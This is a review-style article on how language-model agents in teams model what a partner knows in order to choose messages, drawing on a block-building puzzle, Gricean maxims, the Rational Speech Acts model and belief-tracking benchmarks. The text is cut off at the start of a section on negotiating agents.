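# Theory-of-mind listeners in teams of language models: judging what a partner needs to be told

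## The problem of telling a partner enough and no more

A theory-of-mind listener is a speaker's internal model of its partner. Before sending a message, the speaker uses this model to predict how the partner will interpret it, and chooses or rewords the message accordingly. The idea comes from linguistics and psychology, and researchers now apply it to teams of language models whose members hold different pieces of a problem. A speaker in such a team has to judge what its partner already knows and what else the partner needs to know to act.

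A puzzle with large Lego blocks makes the difficulty easy to see. Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, sat four people around a table. Three of them, the Directors, each had a tablet showing one side of a finished structure, three blocks wide, three deep and three layers high. The fourth, the Builder, had the blocks and no picture. Only the Builder may touch the blocks. The Directors keep their pictures to themselves and do not even know which side they are looking at, but everyone can see what stands on the table. The game ends when all three Directors agree that the structure fits their pictures. The group succeeds only if it really does fit, so a group can finish happily and be wrong. (Leaving out one group that struggled for most of an hour and failed, people took about seven minutes on average.)

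*CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) turns this into a text game in which language models play the Builder and three Directors. On each turn the Builder places a block, removes one, or asks a question. The Directors describe the left, far and right walls, as seen from the Builder's position, and their views overlap only at the two far corners. A small block fills one cell, and a large one fills two neighbouring cells on the same layer. When a large block runs along the far wall into a corner, the far Director sees its full length, but the Director on the adjoining wall sees only its end and takes it for a small block.

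Now suppose the Builder has just put a small blue block in the far left corner. The far Director's picture shows a large orange block filling the rest of that bottom row. Here are three things the Director might write:

- "Put an orange block at the bottom." This is too thin. The Builder does not know the size, the wall or the cells.
- "The far left corner is blue at the bottom." This is redundant. The Builder put the blue block there a moment ago.
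- "On the bottom layer of the far wall, put a large orange block over the middle cell and the corner on your right, next to the blue one." This is an actionable message: the Builder can make the intended move without asking anything further.

How informative a message is depends on who hears it and when. The word "large" matters because the Director on the right also sees orange in that corner and may well call it small. The third message is useful for only one turn, because once the orange block is down, it is as useless as the second.

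### Private information, common ground and the listener inside the speaker

Language-model agents often work under the same conditions as the Directors. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe an agent as a large language model joined to software, such as tools, memory and message channels, that lets it carry out a task with little supervision. Companies split work among several agents, so that one handles a new employee's paperwork, another sets up the computer accounts and a third runs the payroll, and each sees only its own part. Reid and colleagues list "deficient theory of mind", meaning wrong assumptions about what other agents know, want or do, as one of six main ways such teams fail.

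*Private information* means facts about the task that only one agent can see, such as each Director's picture. *Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what another agent knows, believes or intends, and to use that understanding.

*Common ground* is what all parties know and also know that the others know. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Ken and Maggy, who agree one morning to meet at the British Museum at noon. For the plan to be common ground, each must expect the meeting and also believe that the other expects it. In the human version of the puzzle, two Directors may both have the same red corner block on their tablets. That block is shared knowledge, but unlike the blocks on the table, it is not yet common ground, because neither Director knows that the other can see it. People who work together also have to update their common ground "moment by moment"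 as it changes, as Clark and Brennan (1991) put it in *Grounding in communication*.

A *clarification request* is a question the listener asks because a message does not settle what to do. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) gives a good example from recordings of human players. One Director has confirmed that a long block is yellow, but the Builder still cannot tell what colour the block below should be, and asks whether it is green. A different Director answers that the bottom one is green. The Builder then removes a small red block to reach the one beneath. It is fairly common in a group for the missing fact to come from someone who did not give the original instruction, but this cannot happen in a pair.

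The *ToM listener* (short for theory-of-mind listener) is part of the speaker and is easy to confuse with the actual listener. A Director has a ToM listener, while the Builder is a separate agent, and the two can interpret the same sentence differently. In one game logged by Nath and colleagues, a Director running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked for a small green block on the "second level" of its wall. The stack already held two blocks, so the new one belonged on the third layer; the Director had probably counted from zero. The Builder, running on the older GPT-4o mini, took "second level" to mean the second layer from the bottom, and the move failed.

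### Grice's four maxims at the block table

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975 that people in conversation expect one another to be cooperative, and he divided this expectation into four maxims. VanderHoeven and colleagues restate each maxim as a condition on a Director's message.

| Maxim | Condition in the puzzle | A message that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (be truthful) | The Director's view supports every fact in the message | "Put a large yellow block there", when the picture shows orange |
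| Quantity (give as much as the listener needs, and no more) | The message adds nothing from outside the view and omits nothing that is still missing | "Put an orange block at the bottom" |
| Relation (be relevant) | At least one fact in the message is not already true on the board | "Make the far left corner blue", when it is blue |
| Manner (be clear) | The wording allows only one reading | "Put it beside the blue one", when two blue blocks are in view |

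The conditions for quality and relation are easy to accept, but the one for quantity is harder. Taken literally, it requires a Director to list every block that its wall still lacks and that it has not yet mentioned, although the Builder can place only one block per turn. In the first half of the maxim, which Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019) quote in *When redundancy is useful*, Grice asked speakers only to be "as informative as is required" for the purposes of the exchange. When the purpose is the next move, the Director has to give only the colour, size, layer and cells of a single block.

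The relation condition requires at least one new fact but also allows old ones, so "next to the blue one" can stay in the message about the orange block. VanderHoeven and colleagues explicitly allow this because a block already in place can help the listener find the spot for a new one.

Degen and colleagues report that people also routinely ignore the second half of the quantity maxim, which tells speakers not to say more than the exchange requires, though they mostly obey the first half. When shown a small blue pin, a big blue pin and a big red one, people often ask for "the small blue pin" when "the small pin" would do. They add unnecessary colour words more often in varied scenes, at a rate of 27 to 28% in one set of experiments, compared with 4 to 10% in plainer scenes. They don't mention a banana's colour when it is yellow and the only banana present, but they almost always do when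 it is blue.

Degen and colleagues treat words as fitting objects better or worse, rather than as simply true or false of them. An extra adjective that would otherwise look wasteful can then make the listener less likely to pick the wrong object, and the speaker weighs that gain against the effort of saying it. On this account, it is hard to judge a message by its length, because repeating something the listener knows can improve it.

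### How people adjust to a listener, and how they fail to

In 1982, Clark and Murphy gave an early account of *audience design*, the tailoring of an utterance to its addressee. Wu and Cai (2026) review much of the plentiful evidence for it in *A model of rational interlocutors*. In a 1987 study by Isaacs and Clark, people describing postcards of New York used bare place names when they believed the other person was a New Yorker and fuller descriptions when they did not. Parents telling a story from a picture book say "the boy" where "he" might do, and they do so more often with younger children. In a card-matching task, pairs of one native and one non-native speaker used nearly twice as many words as pairs of native speakers.

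Speakers also keep track of individual partners. Two people who settle on a name for an object form what psychologists call a conceptual pact. If one of them suddenly switches to a new name, the other finds it harder to follow than if a stranger had used it.

In an experiment that Wu and Cai cite, people typed to a computer that a start-up screen presented as either a basic or an advanced system. The two systems behaved identically, but people reused the computer's words more when they believed it was the basic one. The difference must therefore have come from their beliefs about the partner rather than its behaviour.

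In other experiments, people seem much less considerate. Horton and Keysar (1996), in *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, had participants describe objects to an addressee. *Common Ground*, a teaching page from the University of Edinburgh, illustrates the set-up with a speaker who sees two triangles of different sizes and an addressee who may see only one. If the addressee sees only one, a speaker who keeps that in mind should just say "the triangle", because a size comparison means nothing to someone who cannot see the other triangle. People in experiments like this often mention the size anyway. Horton and Keysar concluded that speakers first draft an utterance from their own point of view and only then check it against common ground. On that account, a hurried or distracted speaker will say the first draft uncorrected.

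Listeners have the same trouble. In *Limits on theory of mind use in adults* (Keysar, Lin and Barr, 2003), participants moved objects around a grid on the instructions of a partner who could not see some of the objects. When the partner said to move "the tape", this meant a cassette that both people could see, but the participant could also see a roll of tape that was hidden from the partner. Participants tried to move the hidden object in 30% of cases, and 71% of them did so at least once in four chances.

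Rubio-Fernández (2017) argues that the task does not reliably test whether people use theory of mind in communication. The objection has some force, because a participant could get every trial right just by ignoring the covered slots, without considering what the other person knows. The errors people make might therefore come from poor attention.

A related failure is the *curse of knowledge*, in which people who know something struggle to reason like someone who does not. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, cites the best-known demonstration, in which people tapped out familiar tunes and greatly overestimated how often listeners would recognise them. The tappers could hear the melody in their heads, while listeners heard only the taps. A human Director is in much the same position, because "the orange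 one at the end" sounds like a complete instruction to someone looking at the picture.

These findings are less contradictory than they look. The postcard and picture-book studies depend on stable facts about a partner, such as where they live or how old they are, while the triangles and the tape depend on what a particular person can see at a given moment. People seem to be much better at accounting for stable facts. The block puzzle mostly requires tracking a partner's view from moment to moment, since what the Builder needs to hear changes with every block.

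### Three questions that are easy to run together

Claims that a language model "has" theory of mind, or lacks it, tend to blur three questions:

1. Can the model state what its partner knows, if someone asks?
2. Does the model use that knowledge when it writes a message?
3. Does the partner then act correctly?

Having a theory of mind does not guarantee using it. Keysar and colleagues note that children have a sophisticated, adult-like theory of mind by the age of six, yet adults in their study reached for a tape that was hidden from their partner. Those adults would surely have answered correctly if someone had stopped them and asked what their partner could see.

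Each question also needs its own measurement. For the first, an experimenter can quiz the model about its partner. For the second, the experimenter has to compare the message with what the partner lacked at that moment, and for the third, watch the move. Nath and colleagues separate some of these measurements in their version of the puzzle. Each Director writes private reasoning that no other agent reads, then a public message, and the program records what the Builder does. But the private reasoning is mainly about which blocks are missing from the Director's own wall, so it is weak evidence about whether the Director could describe the Builder's knowledge.

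The Builder's move is easy to score but hard to interpret, because a capable Builder can succeed with a vague message and a weak one can fail with a good message. VanderHoeven and colleagues point out that even an instruction with no valid target can lead to a correct block by coincidence. In the orange block example, a Director might correctly report, when asked, that the Builder cannot see the picture of the far wall, but still write "put the orange one at the end." If the Builder then guessed the size and the corner correctly, the turn would get a perfect score even though the Director had told its partner too little.

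## How a speaker scores a message by simulating the listener

A Director could catch the problem with "put the orange one at the end" before sending it by predicting how the Builder would probably respond. The Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model makes that check a calculation. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published its basic form in 2012 as a model of human conversation, and research on ToM listeners has borrowed from it since.

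### From a literal listener to a pragmatic one

Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, explain the model using an example with three faces: one with a hat and glasses, one with only glasses, and one with neither. One of them is the speaker's friend, but the listener doesn't know which. The speaker can say only "my friend has a hat" or "my friend has glasses".

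The model starts with a *literal listener*, L0, who takes a message at face value. L0 throws out every possibility w that would make the message u false, and keeps the rest in proportion to how likely they seemed beforehand:

L0(w | u) ∝ true(u, w) × P(w)

Here true(u, w) is 1 if the message u is true of w and 0 if it is false. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the values are divided by their total to make the probabilities add up to 1. After "hat", L0 gives probability 1 to the friend being the face with both a hat and glasses. After "glasses", L0 gives probability 1/2 to that face and 1/2 to the face with only glasses.

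Next comes the *pragmatic speaker*, S1, who knows the right answer and chooses a message by predicting what L0 will make of it:

S1(u | w) ∝ exp(α × (log L0(w | u) − cost(u)))

The log term is the message's informativeness. It is zero when L0 ends up certain of the right answer and drops as L0 becomes less sure. Cost stands for effort, such as the number of words. The number α sets how strictly the speaker goes for the best message: at zero the choice is random, and at high values the best message nearly always wins. (Goodman and Frank print the cost with a plus sign, which works only if costs are negative numbers. Degen and colleagues subtract it, as here.)

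With α at 1 and no costs, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, and S1 chooses each message in proportion to L0's belief in the right answer. If the friend has both a hat and glasses, "hat" scores 1 and "glasses" scores 1/2, so S1 says "hat" two times out of three. If the friend has only glasses, "glasses" is the only true thing to say.

The *pragmatic listener*, L1, reasons backwards from that speaker:

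L1(w | u) ∝ S1(u | w) × P(w)

When L1 hears "glasses", it compares how likely the speaker would be to say that word for each face. The speaker would certainly say "glasses" for the face with glasses only, but would say it just a third of the time for the face with glasses and a hat, where "hat" is the more probable word. The odds are therefore three to one that the speaker means the face with glasses only.

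People's judgments follow this pattern fairly well. In one web experiment that Goodman and Frank review, participants divided 100 dollars in bets among the possible answers, and the predictions of the model's speaker and listener both correlated strongly with the average bets. The model could add further steps, starting with a speaker who simulates L1, but in several experiments people performed at chance on puzzles that needed those steps. In one more complex game, about 15% of participants showed signs of deeper reasoning.

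### A base speaker in place of cost

S1 has to compare every message on a fixed list. That is easy with two sentences, but a Director can write anything. Nguyen (2023), in *Language Models are Bounded Pragmatic Speakers*, therefore splits the speaker in two. A *base speaker* proposes plausible messages, and a ToM listener scores each by how likely the partner is to recover the intended meaning z:

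S(u | z) ∝ S_base(u | z) × L_ToM(z | u)

This is Bayes' rule, with the base speaker as the prior and the ToM listener as the likelihood. Both also depend on the context, which the notation leaves out.

The formula is closely related to S1. When α is 1, S1's exp(log L0(w | u) − cost(u)) equals L0(w | u) × exp(−cost(u)). This matches the formula if L_ToM replaces the literal listener L0 and the base speaker replaces exp(−cost(u)). A message's cost is then minus the logarithm of its base probability, so phrases that the speaker readily produces have a low cost, and a phrase that it would never produce has an infinite cost.

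Nguyen's version is more flexible in two useful ways. Its base speaker can prefer different phrases for different intentions, whereas a cost term usually depends only on the wording. Its ToM listener also doesn't have to interpret messages literally if the real partner doesn't.

### Scoring three messages about a yellow block

In an invented example, a Director wants the Builder to place a large yellow block on the second layer. The Builder knows the grid position but not the size or the layer. Each of those has two options, so four moves are possible. The Director's base speaker has three candidate messages. The table shows their scores at the start and again after a colleague has said "second layer".

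| Message | Base probability | Listener success at first | Score at first | Listener success after "second layer" | Score after "second layer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The yellow one" | 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.26 | 1/2 | 0.33 |
| "The large yellow one" | 0.3 | 1/2 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.40 |
| "The large yellow one, second layer" | 0.2 | 1 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.27 |

Each score in the first set is the message's base probability times the listener's chance of success, divided by the sum of these products. The products are 0.125, 0.15 and 0.2, and their sum is 0.475. The fullest message scores highest because it is the only one sure to work, although the base speaker alone would favour the shortest. If the Director picked messages at random in proportion to these scores, the Builder would make the right move about 64% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the base speaker alone. If the Director always sent the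 top-scoring message, the Builder would always succeed.

Once the colleague has spoken, the products are 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, so the middle message scores highest. It is now as likely to work as the fullest message, and it ranks higher only because its base probability is higher. The Builder now knows more, although the Director has learned nothing new about the block. If the Director's ToM listener didn't account for the colleague's remark, the Director would still choose the fullest message and repeat "second layer" unnecessarily.

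*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) turns this kind of updating into a game. The speaker reveals one feature of a target object per turn, and the listener replies with the set of objects that still fit. The speaker then has to judge each feature against that smaller set, because a feature that would have been very informative at the start may now rule out nothing.

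### A language model as its own listener

Nguyen argues that any language model is already a bounded pragmatic speaker, in which the same model serves as both the base speaker and the ToM listener. The model's probability for a message is then both the base speaker's probability and the listener's score, so multiplying them gives that probability squared. Squaring doesn't change which message has the highest probability, so the two-part speaker and the plain model prefer the same message.

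This is correct, but a listener built this way ignores what else the speaker could have meant by the same words. It would score "the yellow one" highest simply because the model is most likely to write that phrase. Suppose the Director has the same habits for every yellow block, so that it writes "the yellow one" half the time whichever of the four moves it means. Bayes' rule then gives the intended move a probability of 0.5 / (4 × 0.5), or 1/4. The same calculation gives 0.3 / (2 × 0.3), or 1/2, for the middle message and 0.2 / 0.2, or 1, for the fullest one. These are the success rates in the table. Nguyen's shortcut skips the division, which accounts for the Builder's uncertainty. Nguyen calls the shortcut version of the speaker trivial, and values it mainly as a way to see one model as two parts that engineers can improve separately.

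It is better to ask the model the listener's question directly. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) does this in a game where a speaker gives a clue to a position on a scale. One prompt has the language model propose clues, and another has it judge which position a clue points to. The method multiplies the two probabilities, as in Nguyen's formula, and compares 32 alternative clues. A second pass like this may help, because Nath and colleagues cite earlier reports that language models perform substantially better as listeners than as speakers.

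Nguyen's other claim concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way of training chatbots on people's preferences. People rate the model's replies, and a reward function R learns to predict the ratings. Training then pushes the model towards replies with high predicted ratings, with a penalty, weighted by a number β, for drifting too far from the original model. The ideal result of that training is:

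S(u) ∝ S_original(u) × exp(R(u) / β)

This again has the form of a bounded pragmatic speaker. The original model is the base speaker, and the reward function replaces the ToM listener because it predicts how a person will judge the message. A smaller β gives this prediction more weight. After training, the model no longer uses the reward function, and whatever it has learned about listeners is in its weights.

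### When the rater knew more than the partner

Nguyen points out an important limitation of using a reward function as the listener. It grades a message against a single intention and doesn't show what else a person might take the message to mean. A summary that gets six out of ten might need to be shorter, more faithful, or both. Similarly, the Director couldn't tell from a low grade for "the yellow one" whether the Builder needs to know the size or the layer.

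Another problem arises when the partner knows less than the rater did. A rater usually reads the same prompt as the model. If the prompt included the Director's picture, all three messages about the yellow block would be clear to the rater, and each would have a success rate of 1. The scores would then equal the base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and "the yellow one" would score highest. Training on such ratings would build the curse of knowledge into the model.

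Ratings can also reflect qualities that don't help a Builder. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025), which takes up Nguyen's proposal, uses a theory of polite speech to analyse language models. In this theory, informing the listener competes with social goals and with the impression the speaker makes. A pleasant, well-rounded reply could earn a high rating even if it left out the layer.

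A model trained on ratings may still learn to write for a less informed partner. Nguyen limits the argument to the reward function and says the model may learn to reason about listeners in other ways, for instance by imitating written records of human thought. But the rating step does little to encourage this reasoning unless the raters know as little as the partner will.

### Three ways the scoring can fail

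Nguyen lists three causes of failure. One is *limited search*, in which the base speaker gives the best message too little probability. A Director that hardly ever mentions layers won't include "second layer" among its candidates, so no ToM listener can choose it.

*Flawed pragmatics* means that the ToM listener is wrong about the partner. The Director that ignores its colleague's remark is one case, and the rater with the picture is another. (In a team, the ToM listener also has to allow for a Builder who combines several Directors' messages.)

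With *inefficient inference*, both parts are sound, but the procedure for combining them doesn't find the best message in reasonable time. Suppose the Director draws three candidates from its base speaker and keeps the one the ToM listener rates highest. The fullest message has a base probability of 0.2, so all three draws will miss it about half the time, and ten draws would all miss it about 11% of the time.

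These failures can look identical, since each produces a vague message. Nguyen describes a test from Zhao and colleagues that tells them apart, in which a person ranks the model's own candidate messages. If the person's choice does much better than the model's, the candidates included good messages and the ToM listener failed to recognise them.

### Listeners that learned from captions, partners and novices

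Researchers were building ToM listeners out of small neural networks well before chatbots. The networks mostly played games in which a speaker describes one picture and a listener has to pick it out. The main change between 2016 and 2023 was in whose behaviour the listener model learned from.

Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, trained two networks without partner data, using about 10,000 cartoon scenes with ordinary captions, each written for one scene by itself. The speaker network learned to write captions, and the listener network learned to match a caption to its scene rather than to a random alternative. To describe a scene next to a similar one, the system drew 100 captions from the speaker and scored them with the listener. If both scenes show an owl in a hat but only one has it in a tree, the listener should give the caption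 about the tree a higher score. Human players picked the right scene 81% of the time with this method, compared with 64% for captions straight from the speaker and 69% for an earlier method. On pairs that differed by a single object, the figures were 68%, 53% and 58%.

In development tests, accuracy rose with the number of candidate captions, from 66% with one to 75% with ten, 83% with 100 and 85% with 1,000, so a speaker that considers only a few drafts loses most of the benefit. Andreas and Klein also tried to avoid scoring candidates by training a network to imitate the finished system's captions directly. It reached 69%, hardly better than the base speaker. This gives reason to doubt that a model will learn to account for a listener through training, though their network was shallow and most of its training pairs were easy to tell apart.

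They also found that the base speaker is needed to keep captions fluent. With the listener score alone, captions were accurate but awkward, because an imperfect listener network can give very high scores to strings that no person would say. Raising the base probability to the power 0.02 and the listener score to the power 0.98 restored nearly perfect fluency with little loss of accuracy.

Zhu, Neubig and Bisk (2021), in *Few-shot Language Coordination by Modeling Theory of Mind*, built a theory-of-mind (ToM) listener that adapts to each partner, unlike a listener trained on captions, which is the same for everyone. They created 120 artificial listeners, each with a 5,000-word vocabulary drawn in different proportions from ten languages. They trained the ToM listener on how 80 of these responded to messages, using a method that taught it to adjust quickly after seeing a new partner's choices.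 In sessions of 20 games with ten images each, the speaker had 50 candidate descriptions, five per language. Unfamiliar partners found the right image 37% of the time without a ToM listener, 43% with a fixed RSA-style listener and 58% with the adaptive one.

When the speaker could consult the actual partner instead of its ToM listener, success rose to 91%. This test is much like having a person rank the candidates, and it shows that the problem was pragmatics. Good descriptions were nearly always on the list, but the speaker often couldn't tell which one its partner would understand.

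The same researchers tried the method on household tasks, where the speaker could name a whole job or spell out single actions. The speaker mostly spelled out the actions when there was no penalty for detail. Under a heavy penalty, it mostly named the job and did no better than a speaker choosing at random, because only some listeners could follow such broad instructions.

In Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), *Computational Language Acquisition with Theory of Mind*, the speaker was still learning to talk, with a vocabulary of 200 words. Its ToM listener started untrained and learned to predict the choices of one fluent partner during the same games. Speakers that chose messages by the ToM listener's score reached 88% accuracy whether they were trained on easy or hard sets of images, while identical speakers that ignored the score reached 85% and 83%, respectively. Speakers that used a copy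 of the real partner did about equally well, at 89% and 87%. One stable partner seems much easier to learn to predict than many different ones.

*Speaking the Language of Your Listener* (Takmaz and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment closest to the problem of the well-informed rater. The speaker knew about five kinds of photograph, such as food and vehicles, while each listener had learned about only one. The listener had to pick one image out of six, so guessing would succeed about 17% of the time. On subjects the listener didn't know, success was 19.1% both without simulation and when the speaker simulated a listener as knowledgeable as itself. It rose to 26.7% when the simulation had learned from the less knowledgeable listener's choices. On subjects the listener did know, success rose from 52% without simulation to 65% with the first kind of simulation and 72% with the second.

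A generic ToM listener helped when the speaker and listener shared a subject, but not when the difficulty came entirely from the gap in their knowledge. Even the tailored one left nearly three-quarters of the unfamiliar images misidentified. The program also adapted rather crudely, altering the speaker's internal state and generating a new description whenever the simulation predicted a wrong choice. For a listener that knew only indoor scenes, it described a salad as "must bookshelves in the salad?" Andreas and Klein kept their base speaker to prevent this sort of nonsense.

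### Do language models already choose words this way?

A language model might learn to speak pragmatically from training on human text. Jian and Siddharth (2024), in *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?*, tested this with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model. They used 2,940 games, each with seven pieces of furniture that differed in size, colour, type and orientation. In each game, they compared the probability the model assigned to each possible description with that description's RSA score. The model generated some of the descriptions, and a rule that combined features generated the rest.

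The two sets of scores agreed only loosely. When a rule decided which descriptions were true of which objects, the average correlation was 0.30 for the scores themselves and 0.74 for their rank order. The rank figure overstates how well the model did. The model could separate its own sentences from the rule-built ones and roughly order the whole list, but among its own sentences the rank correlations ran from −0.25 to 0.50. It also tended to prefer descriptions that listed every feature over shorter ones that would have been enough, even though the prompt asked for as few words as possible. Changing α made no real difference. Jian and Siddharth find no clear evidence that the model is a good pragmatic speaker.

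That is a fair conclusion about one small model, but the test judged its descriptions by a formula, and no listener tried to act on them. The formula divides a description's score by its length, so it penalises every unnecessary adjective. People often add such adjectives too, so a model that does the same may be further from RSA but closer to a human speaker. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra words would have helped a listener.

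### When an extra word earns its place

In the basic form of RSA, redundant words are always wasted. In the earlier example of a small blue pin next to a big blue one and a big red one, "small" already makes the listener certain, so "small blue" should score lower.

The result changes if words can fit an object better or worse, as in the account by Degen and colleagues. Suppose, for illustration, that "small" fits the small pin at 0.8 and each big pin at 0.2, because size is relative. Suppose also that "blue" fits blue pins at 0.99 and the red one at 0.01, and that the fits multiply when words combine. The literal listener now picks the right pin 67% of the time after "small" and 80% after "small blue". The colour word helps because it almost rules out the red pin, which "small" alone does not.

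With the same numbers, adding a redundant size word barely helps the listener, which explains why people seldom do it. If the target is the only blue pin, beside a small red one and a big red one, "blue" alone succeeds 98% of the time and "small blue" about 99%. A reliable colour word makes up for a vague size word, so adding colour helps much more than adding size. Experiments have repeatedly found that people add redundant colour words more often than redundant size words, and Degen and colleagues' model reproduces this difference.

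Goodman and Frank give another reason for saying more, which is that the speaker can't be sure how the listener reasons. In the game with three faces, a listener who reasons like L1 would favour the right face after "glasses" alone, but speakers often say "glasses and no hat", which works even if the listener is entirely literal.

Doubts about a partner's attention have the same effect. In the yellow block example, the Builder may have missed the colleague's "second layer". If it did, "the large yellow one" works only half the time. Under the plain formula, the Director should still prefer that shorter message unless the chance of a miss is above two-thirds. Under the weights Andreas and Klein chose, which give effort very little weight, repeating the layer is better even if the chance of a miss is only about 1.7%. A wrong block takes one turn to place and another to remove, so a Director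 has good reason to set its weights closer to theirs.

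## Keeping track of what the partner already knows

A ToM listener can score messages sensibly only if it has an accurate account of what the partner knows. In the yellow block example, a Director that missed its colleague's remark would have repeated it. To avoid this, a speaker needs a running record of what each party saw, who said what to whom, and how the recipient interpreted it.

Gaps in the record produce bad messages, as in this invented exchange. Suppose Directors can also write to each other privately, and several stacks of blocks are already on the table.

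1. The right Director suggests privately to the far Director that they call the far right corner "the tower".
2. The Builder puts a small red block at the bottom of that corner, in full view of everyone.
3. The far Director asks the Builder to put a small red block at the bottom of the far right corner.
4. The far Director asks the Builder to put a small yellow block on top of the tower.

The request in turn 3 is redundant because the far Director didn't record the Builder's move. The request in turn 4 is unusable because the far Director recorded the nickname "the tower" but not who had received it. The Builder has never heard the nickname and can't tell which stack to use. Both requests match what the far Director believes, so checking them for truth wouldn't catch either mistake.

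A listener's understanding is harder to record because nobody can observe it directly. In the logged game where a Director said "second level" but meant the third layer, the Builder received the whole message and still misunderstood it. If the Director had marked the layer as known after mentioning it, the record would have been wrong until the Builder's failed move revealed the misunderstanding.

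### Common ground in the recordings of human players

People playing the block puzzle talk far more than they build. Zhu and colleagues annotated recordings of ten groups. Among the nine groups that succeeded, the average game had 190 utterances, 33 actions by the Builder and 23 gestures in about 424 seconds. They made nearly six utterances per action, and the average utterance was under five words long. The number of utterances varied a lot between groups. One group succeeded with 38, while the group that failed used 1,399.

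Short utterances like these depend heavily on what the players can already see and remember. The researchers tested whether software could reconstruct that shared knowledge. Human annotators turned the speech, gestures and moves into written statements, such as that a red block is on a green one. The researchers then gave these statements to three language models and to a logic program with three rules: people believe what they see, their actions reveal their beliefs, and so do their words. When at least two players accept a statement, the program adds it to their common ground. If a player expresses doubt, the program temporarily removes that player from the group sharing the statement. It deletes the statement if anyone rejects it. This is looser than the usual definition of common ground, because the players don't have to know that the others agree.

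The score measures the overlap between two lists of statements. It is twice the number of statements they share, divided by their combined length. If a model lists ten statements and six of them are among the eight correct ones, it scores 12/18, or 0.67. Each cell in the table gives the average score per turn, followed by the score for the whole dialogue.

| Test | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | GPT-5 mini / GPT-5 | Logic program |
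|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infer the structure from the moves alone | 0.22 / 0.05 | 0.28 / 0.11 | 0.38 / 0.16 | not tested |
| Infer the structure from speech, gestures and moves | 0.12 / 0.47 | 0.14 / 0.67 | 0.03 / 0.25 | 0.06 / 0.37 |
| Infer the common ground (overlap with the logic program) | 0.14 / 0.22 | 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.29 / 0.36 | (yardstick) |

(The researchers used GPT-5 where GPT-5 mini left out parts of its answer.)

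When speech and gestures were included, the small Qwen model recovered the final structure better than the logic program did, and the GPT models did worst. Comparing the two structure tests is risky because the models had to draw grids in one and list relations between blocks in the other.

The low scores for common ground are also hard to interpret. They show that the models disagreed with the logic program, but either account could be the better one, because the program was itself poor at recovering what the group had built. Even in the easiest dialogue, where the program scored 0.89 on the final structure and Qwen scored 0.90, no model's account of the common ground overlapped with the program's by more than 0.43.

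Oddly, Qwen and the GPT models matched the program perfectly on the group that failed. Those players were so confused that the program found almost no common ground, and the models returned empty or nearly empty lists. The models could apparently tell when a group agreed on very little, but had much more trouble identifying what the other groups agreed on. Two of the three models were very small, and all three are older than the best models of 2026.

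### Who knows what in a conversation

*LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2025) tested belief tracking directly. It used recordings of a search task in which one person moves through a set of rooms while a partner elsewhere gives directions from an incomplete map. After each of 1,142 utterances in six dialogues, a language model wrote down what each partner believed, wanted and had agreed to do. Two students did the same from the transcripts. Annotators who could also watch the video produced the answer key.

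The table adds up the errors across the six dialogues.

| Error | o3-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemma 8.5B | People without video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction: the partners get opposite beliefs about one fact | 181 | 931 | 813 | 958 |
| Omission: an update is missing | 394 | 930 | 1 | 383 |
| Unsupported belief: the key neither confirms nor refutes it | 645 | 1,510 | 446 | 233 |
| False belief: the key shows something else | 18 | 25 | 5 | 3 |

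People were best at not inventing beliefs, but they produced many contradictions, so the task is hard for anyone who can't see the rooms. The rest of the ranking is unreliable because each model judged its own records, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged the human students' records. When the researchers checked one dialogue by hand, o3-mini's judgments were right 88% of the time, but Claude's judgments of the students' records were right only 52% of the time, and nearly half of the errors it reported were not errors.

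The models' mistakes clustered in utterances about locations and in hesitant or garbled speech. This is a problem for a Director, whose messages are nearly all about locations.

FANToM, a benchmark from 2023, uses small talk in which people come and go, so some of them miss information. A model reads the whole conversation and then answers questions about what someone believes, who could answer a given question and who has access to a given fact. On the strictest measure, a model gets credit for a scenario only if it answers every question about beliefs correctly. The best model in 2023, GPT-4, did this for 12.3% of scenarios.

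Lukas Frei re-ran a fifth of the benchmark in 2026 on much stronger models. GPT-5.5 reached 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. Humans scored 87.5% in the original study. Frei used a language model to grade the answers, whereas the original study used simple text-matching rules, so some of the improvement may come from the grading.

The newer models were good at choosing between two descriptions of one person's belief, but weaker at listing everyone who knew something. People scored about the same on both tasks. A speaker in a team needs the second skill, because it has no set of descriptions to choose from.

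Frei describes two opposite errors. Claude Opus 4.8 treated a participant called Nathaniel as knowing a story that another participant had finished before Nathaniel arrived. GPT-5.5 left a participant called Cash off a list, apparently because Cash had never commented on the matter, even though Cash had heard the exchange. The first error would lead a speaker to leave out something its partner needs, and the second would lead it to repeat something its partner has already heard.

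Some answers in the benchmark's answer key are doubtful. In one conversation, Collin greets Nina as "Elena", the name of someone who had already heard about Collin's family tradition. According to the key, Collin thinks Nina doesn't know about the tradition. A model answered that Collin thinks Nina does, which is reasonable if Collin has mistaken her for Elena.

### When the reader's own interests affect the record

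A model answering FANToM questions is an outside observer with nothing at stake. Agents in a team have their own information and goals, which can distort their view of a partner. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this distortion in *Mind or Message?*, using 160 negotiations between language models they don't name. Each negotiator had a private sheet dividing 100 points among five issues, and the two negotiators always had different top priorities.

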